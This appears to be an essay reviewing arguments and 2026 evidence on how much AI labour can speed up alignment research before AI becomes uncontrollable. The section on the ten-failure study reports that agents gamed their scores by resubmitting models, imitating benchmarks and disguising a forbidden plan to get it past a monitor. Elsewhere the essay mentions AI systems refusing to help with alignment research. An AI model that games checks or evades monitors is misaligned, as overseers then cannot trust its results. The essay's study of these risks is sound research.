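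*Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?* gives a reason to doubt that they will. AI companies already employ many human researchers, and most of them work on capabilities. A company that thinks this is the right use of its staff will probably use AI systems of similar ability the same way. Its nearest competitor will be at most a few months behind, so it can keep saying that it has to stay ahead. The companies might answer that their current systems are far from dangerous and that their priorities will change when the danger is close. The post argues that this is hard to believe of companies that already behave recklessly.

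A commenter replied that companies may not have to raise the share of resources they spend on alignment. If a company spends 5 per cent both before and after it has human-level AI, its alignment workforce will become more capable as the problem becomes harder. That might be enough, although more would be better. In Cotra's example, however, only 100 of 100,000 workers (0.1 per cent) work on safety, whereas a 5 per cent share would be 5,000. Another commenter worried that companies would fund only the alignment work their products need to function.

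Governments could require companies to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety research, but somebody would have to decide what counts as safety research. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra said this would take regulators with much more technical knowledge than governments have now. Companies could agree to use half their computing power for safety, so that none of them fell behind, but such a contract would probably raise problems under competition law. She hoped they would instead raise the share steadily as AI systems improved, because large companies are bad at sudden changes. Her interviewer feared that a company with no plans in place might still be debating the change when it became too late to make it.

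Besides hiring researchers early or trying to preserve late time, a foundation could also pay for AI labour directly. Cotra said that more than 80 per cent of Open Philanthropy's grant money paid human salaries, and that within a few years most of it might pay for computing power. If a foundation's money raised the alignment speed-up in the three-month stretch from four times to five, researchers would do 15 months of work instead of 12. That gain of three months is smaller than the four months of work that a preserved month would have added. The company with the best systems may also refuse to sell access to them, or charge far too much because it wants the chips for its own research. Cotra suggested that a foundation could hedge against high prices by owning chips or shares in companies such as Nvidia. It would still need an agreement to run the latest models.

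### Why not pause instead

If twelve months is too short, an obvious alternative is to pause AI development when the window opens. Cotra answered that pausing is compatible with using AI for protective work, and that she hoped people would pause right at the brink. Using AI this way gives them something to do during the pause. It also makes the decision less all-or-nothing, since developers can choose how much of their AI labour to put into building more powerful AI.

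In the 24-month example, suppose developers cut the capabilities speed-up from eightfold to fourfold but keep the alignment speed-up at eightfold. The stretch then lasts 6 months instead of 3, and researchers do 48 months of alignment work instead of 24. A complete three-month pause would give the same total, but a slower advance also lets researchers study more capable systems, not just those they already know how to control. Cotra thought advancing a little further might often be worthwhile, especially if developers steered progress towards useful skills such as biodefence and away from dangerous ones.

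She wanted the transition to take ten or twenty years instead of one. She preferred to move forward slowly, with many small pauses and changes of direction, and opposed stopping for ten years and then resuming at full speed, because that would produce a sudden jump. If the transition took ten years and alignment research ran at four times human speed throughout, the nine additional years would allow the equivalent of 36 years of work at human speed. No single company with a one-month lead could extend the transition this much on its own.

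Carlsmith, who also favoured restraint, warned that developers could build an alignment MVP too late, or give it too little computing power, money and staff time. He doubted that governments and companies would manage a sustained global pause, so he did not want to rely on one. He considered automation so important partly because less restraint may be enough if AI systems do much of the alignment research.

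People might be unable to get any useful alignment research out of AI systems, either because nobody can check the results or because the systems refuse to help. Cotra thought that would be a bad situation even with a long slowdown, because people would have to do the work alone. A preserved month would then add only one month of human work, so late time would lose the extra value that AI labour gives it, even though the need to slow down would be greater than ever.

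## 2025: What early human researchers add if AI work needs their judgement

AI systems might do good alignment research only when the people directing them understand the problem well. If so, early researchers would contribute both through the work they finish before crunch time and through the research they get from AI systems during it. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel made this argument in a 2025 forum post, *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*.

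### The additive and multiplicative models

In the additive model, only the total amount of human and AI research matters. Gietelink Oldenziel thought this model underlies the view that present work adds little. He saw a related assumption in campaigns to pause AI. Most campaigners admit that a pause cannot last forever, so unless they hope for a very long one, they must expect research to speed up later.

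In the multiplicative model, people increasingly act as research managers, with AI systems as their graduate students. Progress depends on how well people can direct the systems and judge their results. Gietelink Oldenziel suggested that understanding gained today could be worth ten times as much research at crunch time, though he did not derive the figure. In symbols:

additive: R = H + A

multiplicative: R = U × A

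Here R is the useful research done in crunch time and H is the part people do themselves. A is what AI systems would do with today's quality of supervision, and U is the quality of supervision at crunch time compared with today's. If U is 1.1, the same AI systems on the same chips produce 10 per cent more useful research.

The earlier example had nine ordinary years followed by one year of crunch time at a multiplier of 20. Having 10 per cent more researchers added 0.9 units over the ordinary years and, if AI output rose in proportion, 2 units in the crunch year. An extra month of crunch time added about 1.7 units. The table extends the comparison to lower multipliers, with the researchers staying to the end in both models.

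| Research multiplier | One extra late month | 10% more researchers, additive | 10% more researchers, multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.67 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

If crunch time lasts twelve months, the early researchers add more than an extra month would, however productive the AI systems are, because a 10 per cent rise in output over that time is worth 1.2 extra months at the old rate. An extra month can add more if crunch time is shorter. At a multiplier of 20, the researchers add only 0.5 units during a three-month crunch time, or 1.4 in all, compared with 1.67 from the extra month. The two options are equal when crunch time lasts about 4.6 months.

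Each investment also makes the other more valuable. With 10 per cent more researchers, an extra late month yields 1.83 units instead of 1.67. So someone who accepts the multiplicative model has a reason to value late time more, even though the model weakens the case for gaining that time by reducing early research.

The doubtful assumption is that 10 per cent more researchers would produce 10 per cent more AI output. The extra researchers could raise output simply by supervising more AI systems, but they would not need to start nine years early to do that. If a supervisor needs three years' experience, the field could hire them three years before crunch time. This would add at most 0.3 early units and the same 2 late units, so the field would get up to 2.3 units for four years of extra salaries, instead of 2.9 units for ten years.

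If the gain comes from better ideas instead, headcount measures it poorly. Two people who learn the same thing may direct AI systems no better than one. A single good idea, however, could make the whole AI workforce more useful. At a multiplier of 20, the extra researchers contribute more than the extra month if they raise the last year's output by at least 3.8 per cent.

One commenter on the post offered some informal support for the multiplicative model. They found language models useful only for questions whose answers they almost knew already, because they could then quickly recognise the correct answer, which usually came after several convincing wrong ones. They thought of the models as multiplying competence, including negative competence. This is one person's experience with the models of 2025, and it does not show how much supervision later systems will need.

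Someone else asked whether current safety research therefore matters more for training researchers than for its results. Gietelink Oldenziel had not meant that and thought both mattered. He also wanted people to work on ambitious ideas that the next generation of AI would not immediately make obsolete.

### Better oversight or more expertise

Another commenter accepted that supervision might limit AI research, but thought early researchers should respond differently. Someone who wants AI systems to solve a particular problem can study that problem to supervise them better, or can work on scalable oversight, which means methods of supervising AI that still work as the systems become more capable. Examples are monitoring a model's written reasoning or internal activity, having AI systems debate each other, and checking results by formal proof.

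The commenter expected oversight research to help more, because it would let people use more powerful models at the same risk of catastrophe and would help with everyone's problems instead of just one. Suppose AI labour is spread equally over ten problems. Expertise that raises output on one by 10 per cent raises the total by 1 per cent, so a method that raises output on all ten by 2 per cent is twice as useful.

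The commenter also doubted that a shortage of expert supervisors would hold research back for very long. In the example, the length of this shortage matters in the same way as the length of crunch time. If the shortage lasts less than 4.6 months, the extra month is worth more than the extra researchers.

But the idea of "the same risk" depends on being able to compare risks, and a participant in the discussion answered that people cannot yet do this scientifically, pointing out that experts' estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe range from 99 per cent to 0.0001 per cent. On this view, monitoring cannot support a well-founded decision to use a more powerful model until more basic research shows how to measure the danger, so expertise in the underlying problem would be necessary after all.

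The commenter replied that experts should disagree much less about whether a particular model, used in a particular way, will cause a particular catastrophe, especially after people have tested the model. The other participant thought nobody could put scientific numbers on these narrower risks either. The commenter then proposed a weaker standard, requiring only that a company's safety team be equally worried by the two plans.

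A team can use this standard to choose the safer of two ways of using a model without knowing either probability, but not to decide whether the safer one is acceptable. The team may also be equally worried by two plans because it has missed the same danger in both. Oversight methods may therefore be worth developing early without replacing research on the dangers themselves. People still have to develop these methods before crunch time, so the objection favours one kind of early work over another and gives little support to the idea that early work is marginal.

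### Months of preparation for days of late work

Another argument for early research is that months of preparation could be worthwhile if they save days, or even hours, once a developer has trained its first model that could cause a catastrophe. The premises are that current experiments are poor guides to such models, because none exist yet, and that about 90 per cent of the real work will happen between the developer training its first one and starting to use it inside the company. Each day of waiting in that period could cost a billion dollars of revenue, and the company might have far fewer safety researchers than the whole field has now.

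Early experiments can save time even if they don't give precise answers. They may suggest which of two techniques to try first, or produce software that researchers can reuse. They also help the field learn who is good at which kind of work.

Such a trade is more plausible when it saves time for a whole team. Suppose one researcher spends three months, or about 60 working days, on a tool that saves 30 people one day each in crunch time. The tool is worth building if a crunch-time day is worth more than two early days. If it saves each person only two hours, a crunch-time day has to be worth more than eight early days.

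Preparation can also reduce the delay in putting AI systems to work. In one optimistic estimate, AI systems make safety research three times as fast for a year, then ten times as fast for another year. That would produce 13 years of research in two years, a gain of 11. Delays in adopting the systems, the burden of using them safely and the difficulty of speeding up safety work are assumed to halve the gain, to about six years. If people could recover half of that loss by building the necessary software and gaining experience beforehand, the preparation would be worth nearly three years of the whole field's work.

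One critic warned that misleading experiments might leave people too confident in the wrong ideas as they enter crunch time, causing them to lose time or miss a fatal problem. The proponent conceded that this was a real risk but thought experienced researchers usually treated such results cautiously, while junior ones tended to read too much into them. The critic doubted that even experienced researchers were cautious enough. Reusable software stays useful even if an experiment's result is wrong, so it is a safer reason to run the experiment than what the result seems to show about future systems.

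### Giving AI systems something to continue

Early research can also help even if nobody has finished it. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued that people could ask future AI systems to continue an incomplete line of research. Without it, people would have to rely more on the systems' own judgement about what to study. It can therefore make sense to start on a problem that would take human researchers decades. Nesov thought this applied especially to agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and decide, and less to research with possible short-term uses, such as studying the inner workings of current models.

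A human head start may also save serial time. Cotra argued in the 80,000 Hours interview that a deep theoretical solution may need several insights, each building on the previous one. Even 100 AI systems working in parallel would have to find the first insight before they could look for the next. Suppose a solution takes four insights and AI systems need a month for each. If people have already found the first two, they save two months of crunch time.

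An unfinished idea is less useful when the aim is to change how developers build AI. A critic of an early version of Nesov's argument pointed out that a nearly complete, safer alternative, openly supported by part of the AI safety community, is very different from a few ideas an AI could develop. The reply was that people could not build a full replacement for the largest models within two years, so even a well-developed alternative would need AI help. But a more complete idea would need less of that help.

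Someone also has to assign AI systems to the research. Nikola Jurkovic, commenting on Nesov's post, expected the leaders of AI companies to do this, unless they left the decision to the systems. On that view, researchers should make their ideas credible to these companies and build the reputation they would need to be hired as supervisors. johnswentworth, also commenting, thought outside researchers could simply use the public models as long as one leading company kept selling access, and that they should learn to use them well.

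Others in the discussion answered that companies might keep most of their computing power for themselves, or stop selling models that were too useful for cyberattacks. Even a short delay in access could matter if progress sped up, because ninety days might then separate systems as different as GPT-2 and GPT-4. To prepare for both continued and restricted access, researchers would need to learn to use public models and build relationships inside the companies.

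Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, thought short timelines made long-term research less useful, perhaps by a factor of ten. He argued that it takes time from work on existing systems and policy, and that a mistaken theory could mislead AI researchers. He also suspected that theorists liked the argument because it justified what they already wanted to do. The factor of ten is a guess, but the drawbacks he describes are real. Nesov's argument is strongest for research already under way that needs only a clear account of its open problems. It gives less reason to start a large new programme, which might produce nothing that an AI could use before crunch time.

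### What to do before crunch time

One participant in the discussion of Gietelink Oldenziel's post listed three kinds of work for the early years. The first is solving the problems that stand in the way of using AI safely for research, such as oversight. The second is work that AI will do little to speed up, including policy and very conceptual questions. The third is looking for problems that a few years of effort could turn into ones that AI can handle easily.

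In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra similarly suggested asking where AI systems will be weakest compared with people, and concentrating on that now. Public agreement, like stockpiles, takes a long time to build. People may need years to get used to the idea that the United States and China could sign a treaty to slow AI and use the time for protective work. If the idea is unfamiliar when crunch time begins, they may not think to have AI systems work out the details.

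She also wanted governments to remove minor rules that slow their own use of AI. Otherwise companies would have "fast cars" while their regulators still had horses and buggies. Organisations that do useful safety work could assign a team to watch for tasks that AI has become able to do.

Jurkovic recommended delaying projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes the engineering easier. For example, a team could spend seven months on one large project now. It could instead spend six months planning that project in detail and completing ten small ones, then finish the large one in two months with help from AI agents. The second schedule takes a month longer but completes ten more projects. It fails if the agents are not good enough after six months, or if the small projects need software from the large one.

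Cotra expected foundations to move much of their spending from salaries to AI use, and she wanted them to start before crunch time. Open Philanthropy was already paying for many grantees' ChatGPT subscriptions and access to models. She suggested accounting for this spending separately, so that the foundation could see whether it was rising as fast as AI capabilities. She also suggested that grantees keep testing which parts of their work they could automate. If AI became very good at mathematics, for instance, the foundation might fund more mathematical safety research.

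The sums could soon become too large for the usual grant approval process. At Open Philanthropy, a junior employee usually proposed a grant and then had to convince two to four layers of management. Cotra did not think this would work for a billion-dollar purchase of AI labour. Her interviewer imagined a foundation hesitating because it feared spending $10 billion on a false alarm. Cotra also worried that AI might become excellent at safety research while remaining poor at grantmaking. The foundation's staff would then have little personal experience of how useful AI had become, just when they needed to spend heavily on it.

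How far a foundation should shift its money from salaries to computing depends on whether AI workers replace human researchers or need them. If AI workers replace them and cost less, nearly all the money should go to AI. If AI workers need human supervision, a simple version of the multiplicative model makes research output proportional to spending on people times spending on computing. With a budget of 10, spending 8 on people and 2 on computing gives 16. Shifting to 5 on each raises that to 25, but shifting further, to 2 on people and 8 on computing, brings it back to 16. A foundation could use the regular tests Cotra proposed to find out which case it is in.

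### When nobody knows which years are the last

All this advice is easier to follow if people know when crunch time will begin. Forethought compared three scenarios, in which AI systems fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It asked how much good the same effort would do in each scenario, and called this leverage. Someone choosing what to work on then has to multiply the leverage in each scenario by that scenario's probability.

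For work on preventing an AI takeover, leverage is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Forethought estimated how good that future would be by multiplying the chances of avoiding several other failures, such as a tiny group seizing power or a catastrophic war. Two of its researchers separately estimated that it would be about 1.3 and 1.5 times as valuable in the 2035 case as in the 2027 case. So if a researcher could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case, they would have to reduce it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to have higher leverage there.

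Forethought believed experienced researchers who could start immediately might well meet that condition, because a field with little time left would be short of people rather than money. Detailed plans based on existing techniques are most useful if little time remains. Recruiting students and supporting politicians early in their careers pay off only if timelines are longer. Efforts to improve the future in other ways, assuming no takeover, have the most leverage if timelines are ten years or more.

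The ratios of 1.3 and 1.5 are weak evidence, since Forethought admitted that estimates made on another day could easily have put the 2027 case ahead. Its distinction between people and money looks more reliable, because training researchers and starting projects takes time however valuable the future is.

Ord's *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, discusses how to plan without choosing one date. Ord used a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, of when AI might match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27 per cent chance of such AI by then. His forecast implies a 28 per cent chance during the current US presidential term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after that and 24 per cent later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65 per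 cent chance of choosing the wrong one.

Ord did not want people to wait until they knew more, because by then they would have time only for hasty and crude measures. In July 2026, according to Wiblin's summary of an interview with him, he still could not rule out transformative AI within nine months, although his median was 2038. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists common mistakes, including treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

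Ord recommended that the field as a whole do a mix of work aimed at different dates. By 2035, other companies might lead AI development, China might make more of its own advanced chips, and public opinion might allow much stricter regulation, so plans that depend on particular companies or politicians could lose their value. Founding a field, training students or doing basic research could be useful several years later under many different conditions. Ord guessed that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it would remain the best about half the time even after allowing for the chance that AI arrives early.

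A commenter on Ord's essay thought most people should still concentrate on short timelines. The commenter gave fully automated AI research a 50 per cent chance within five years, and expected work aimed at short timelines to be more useful if AI took longer than work aimed at long timelines would be if AI came soon. This is plausible for oversight methods and researchers' skills, but less so for a treaty or a new generation of researchers, which take years of work before they produce results.

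Uncertainty about the date also changes the comparison with an extra late month. Suppose a programme takes three years to train 10 per cent more researchers, who contribute nothing until then but raise AI output by 2 units if crunch time comes later. Ord's forecast gives about a 90 per cent chance that transformative AI takes more than three years, so the programme is worth about 1.8 units. With Kokotajlo's 73 per cent chance that his version of advanced AI arrives after 2028, it is worth about 1.5. Both values are slightly too high, because crunch time begins before transformative AI arrives. The value of the late month must also be discounted, because nobody can be sure of getting it. Even on Kokotajlo's figures, paying for the month is better only if the chance of getting it is above about 88 per cent.

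## 2026: What AI systems have done for alignment research

Until 2026, estimates of the research multiplier were mostly guesses. Larsen and colleagues' range of 5 to 10, for example, was a judgement about AI assistants that nobody had yet built. In 2026 several teams let AI systems do alignment research with little human help, and Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their own research AI now does. These results help estimate how much AI speeds up alignment research, which determines what a late month is worth. They are weaker evidence on whether alignment research is speeding up more than capabilities research. If both speed up equally, the total alignment work done before AI becomes uncontrollable stays the same.

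### Training out ten known failures

The best evidence that AI can do some alignment research by itself comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner. They had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train bad behaviour out of small open models.

The agents worked on ten failures: sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), complying with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data a model is processing), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants) and concealing uncertainty. All ten are widely studied and have public benchmarks.

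Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent the trained model to a separate evaluator. The agents could read one another's results and reuse one another's code. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, rejected methods that copied answers from a stronger model or used data from the tests.

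The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that the training closed:

gap closed = (trained − untrained) / (1 − untrained)

If training raises a model's score from 40 to 85 per cent, it closes 45 of the 60 points between the model and a perfect score, or 75 per cent of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean to penalise unevenness. A method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 per cent on another gets 30 per cent, where an ordinary average would give it 50. A method that makes no progress on any one benchmark gets zero overall. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly made a model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

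The agents made progress on all ten failures, closing between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, according to Anthropic. For every failure, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also reduced most of the failures in Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

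A smaller experiment came closer to what people hope to do in crunch time, which is to use one model to align a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. The best solution used only about 2,400 training examples.

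Anthropic calculated that this used data roughly 15,000 times as efficiently as its normal procedure. But the research multiplier depends on time, so the relevant comparison would be with the hours Anthropic's staff spent on the normal procedure. The experiment also covered only the ten failures, while a company's alignment training has to deal with many others.

The researchers' monitoring system found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. Others made training data that imitated the benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a method that the study reported. But the agents were not trying very hard to hide what they were doing, and a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring or select only its best runs.

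### The comparison with human researchers

The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The researchers implemented the ideas and tested them on the same benchmarks.

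The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. On the other four, the agents needed an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea.

Anthropic does not call this a direct comparison, because the agents continually revised their ideas after seeing how they performed, and the people could not. A person who learned that an idea had made the model worse at mathematics could probably have fixed at least some of the damage.

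The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods per failure, so luck inflates it. If 150 equally good methods were scored with normally distributed noise, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above their true quality. Luck inflates the best human score much less, because there were only about four human ideas per failure.

In Anthropic's deception results, the agents' lead over humans depends heavily on whether averages or best results are compared. The agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average across several runs, while six human researchers averaged 20 per cent. But the agents' best method performed only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal, which puts that proposal at roughly 60 to 70 per cent. One person working for eight hours without feedback therefore came fairly close to a team of agents that had two days of feedback.

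The agents were much cheaper, though. Each cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips used for training, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128, compared with up to $1,200 for one person's eight hours. This is a strong argument for foundations to fund AI labour rather than salaries for problems of this kind.

In another test, the researchers started each of 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents in 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. This counts against the multiplicative model for this type of work, because direction from experienced people did not make the AI research more productive. The agents may still have needed human knowledge, since both groups began by reading the same human literature.

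They relied heavily on that literature. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which built on a technique published in 2023. When the researchers removed the literature review from one sycophancy run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. Each condition was run only once, so the result is only suggestive. Still, the automated research here drew on early research, though not on additional advice from researchers.

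Two other projects from Anthropic and its fellowship programme had similar results earlier in the year. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human intervention. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reported that agents outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. That task is closer to the central problem of crunch time, when people may have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, but the agents could again measure their success by testing the strong model's performance.

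### Research questions that need judgement

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that no benchmark could settle. For each of two unpublished papers, they gave an agent the central question and asked people who had written the paper to review the result. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not look up the answers.

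One paper, partly from the UK's AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model that analyses tables has changed too much for the model to be reliable. The agents, which again ran on Opus 4.8, had to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. Each had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 to run the model, and separate credits for experiments.

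The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

The reviewers nevertheless judged both papers clear rejections, giving the persona paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own first ideas, but the agents tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents then wrote papers about negative results that their experiments were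 too weak to support.

More feedback did not help. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the weaknesses that the human reviewers later identified. The agents' own review system never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but they needed to start again with a different approach. They also left more than half of their budget for running the model unspent.

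Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, in case the original set-up had caused the first agent's problems. The new agent found a more realistic dataset but had many of the same problems. It also spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, which left little to test the one it chose.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months answering the same question themselves and might have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence, and they acknowledged that this could have influenced the study's design. The researchers also could not test Anthropic's strongest model. I would be surprised if these problems explained scores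 of 1 and 2, but they could matter a lot for a later model whose papers are nearly good enough.

The experiment also excluded human supervision by design. A researcher who checked in on the first day could have told the agent that its dataset was too small, which might have kept the other five days from being wasted. If a few hours of expert judgement can make several days of competent engineering useful, the multiplicative model fits this kind of research well, but Kirgis and colleagues did not test whether they can.

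The failures were at least easy to see. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* distinguishes between finding no solution, when people know they have failed, and missing a systematic error, when they wrongly believe they have succeeded. The agents in these experiments reported their negative results honestly, and the reviewers easily recognised weak papers. Research of this quality wastes some of crunch time, but it is unlikely to persuade a developer that a dangerous system is safe.

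### How much of the work has a score

The two studies used the same model, so the difference in results comes largely from the tasks. An agent whose task is scored can try 150 methods and keep the best, but an agent with an open question has to decide which evidence would answer it and when to abandon an approach. Trying more things does not help if the agent cannot tell which are promising.

The research multiplier therefore depends on how much of alignment research has a reliable score. Suppose that this share is q, that AI does this part k times as fast, and that everything else takes as long as before. If the field needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, the multiplier is

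1 / (1 − q + q/k)

| Share of research with a reliable score | Multiplier if AI does that part 20 times as fast | Multiplier if that part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 10 |

In the ten-year example, an extra month at the end was worth more than ten per cent more early researchers only if the multiplier was above 10.8. Even if AI instantly did all the alignment research that can be reliably scored, that part would have to be about 91 per cent of the total to reach this multiplier.

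People can increase the share of alignment research that AI agents can do by building benchmarks for problems that lack them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents look for promising methods, and people refine the results. People can build benchmarks before crunch time, which would make AI labour more productive later. But nobody can build a benchmark for a failure that nobody has noticed, and some failures may be too rare to measure or may appear only in more capable models.

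Slow tests are another limit. The agents could try so many methods because each training run took only half an hour. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for several days. If each test took three days, five agents would need 90 days to run 150 tests, instead of at most two days. More chips would let them run more tests at once, but they would have fewer chances to learn from one result before choosing the next test. According to the study, slow feedback may cause alignment to improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

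Capabilities research also has many tasks with scores. Kirgis and colleagues list experiments in which agents beat human experts at speeding up the training of small language models and at improving the software that runs automated experiments. The ten-failure study did not include a capabilities task for comparison, so it is good evidence that AI can speed up part of alignment research, but not that alignment is gaining more than capabilities research.

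Alignment could still gain more than capabilities research if a shortage of researchers limits it more, and Wen and colleagues say that the field has far more promising research directions than people to pursue them. But the most important alignment questions may be among those for which there is no score. The persona paper was closer to alignment than the paper on tables, and the agents failed on both in much the same way. If alignment research requires more of the judgement the agents lacked than capabilities research does, this weakness will hold alignment back more.

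### What the companies measured

The companies' own figures cover AI research as a whole. In September, Raj's *AI is now building AI* described an index Anthropic had created to track how much of its research and development Claude does. The index runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3 Claude "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

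Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent, but was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

These percentages are hard to convert into a multiplier. If they represent shares of staff time, and people no longer spend any time on the work Claude leads, that would free 26 per cent of their time and let them do about 1.35 times as much work (1/0.74). Claude's help with the rest would raise this figure, and the time people spend supervising Claude would lower it.

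Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a more direct estimate for Mythos, another Anthropic model. Its best guess is that AI had the same effect as making Anthropic's staff work about 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times as fast for research engineering alone. This low-confidence estimate from outside the company is far below the fourfold gain in the title.

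Surveying the staff may not settle the matter. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites its own research on how difficult it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before AI fully automates it.

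If a speed-up of 1.55 applied equally to alignment and capabilities research, the 24-month stretch in the earlier example would take about 15.5 months. On these figures, AI was already speeding up research noticeably by 2026, so crunch time had arguably begun, but a month of it produced only about as much research as one and a half ordinary months. The true speed-up may be lower, because experiments need chips as well as staff.

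OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

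If a day of agent work were worth as much as a day of human work, the organisation would be doing 4.1 times as much as its people could do alone. But OpenAI counted how long the agents ran, which can be very different from how much they achieved. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was only a tiny part of what the agents produced, and people still chose the research priorities and judged the results. Kirgis and colleagues found the same division between engineering and judgement.

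OpenAI was also running more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. But its computing power had grown considerably over the same period, so AI agents may explain only part of the increase.

OpenAI did not publish a separate figure for alignment research, and warned that nobody can assume alignment will keep pace with capabilities. Anthropic reported that in one week in July, about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work. For research driven by AI, the safety share was about 12 per cent.

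Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any given time in August. If it divided them as it divided the computing power, about 3,600 would have been working on safety. At the 0.1 per cent share in Cotra's pessimistic example, only 30 would have been. So at least one company was already giving safety much more of its AI labour than she feared.

But not all safety work is alignment research. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the 6 to 12 per cent as going to safety monitoring, which would make the share for alignment research smaller. Anthropic also cautioned that computing power is an imperfect measure, because safety research can take a lot of time without using many chips. The figures also cover only one week, so they cannot show a trend.

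*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that existing evidence is not good enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that nearly all of this evidence depends on what companies choose to release. The most useful missing figure for assessing the crunch-time argument is how long comparable alignment and capabilities projects take with and without AI.

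### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

How long crunch time lasts depends partly on whether faster AI research makes the next round of research faster still. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this as a set of feedback loops. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the loop's overall strength.

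Take a simple case with one loop, where a 1 per cent improvement in AI leads to enough additional research to improve AI by another 0.5 per cent. An initial improvement of 10 per cent then leads to further improvements of 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, and all the improvements, including the first, add up to about 20 per cent. If the figure is 1.2 instead of 0.5, the further improvements are 12 per cent, 14.4 per cent and so on, and progress accelerates until something else limits it.

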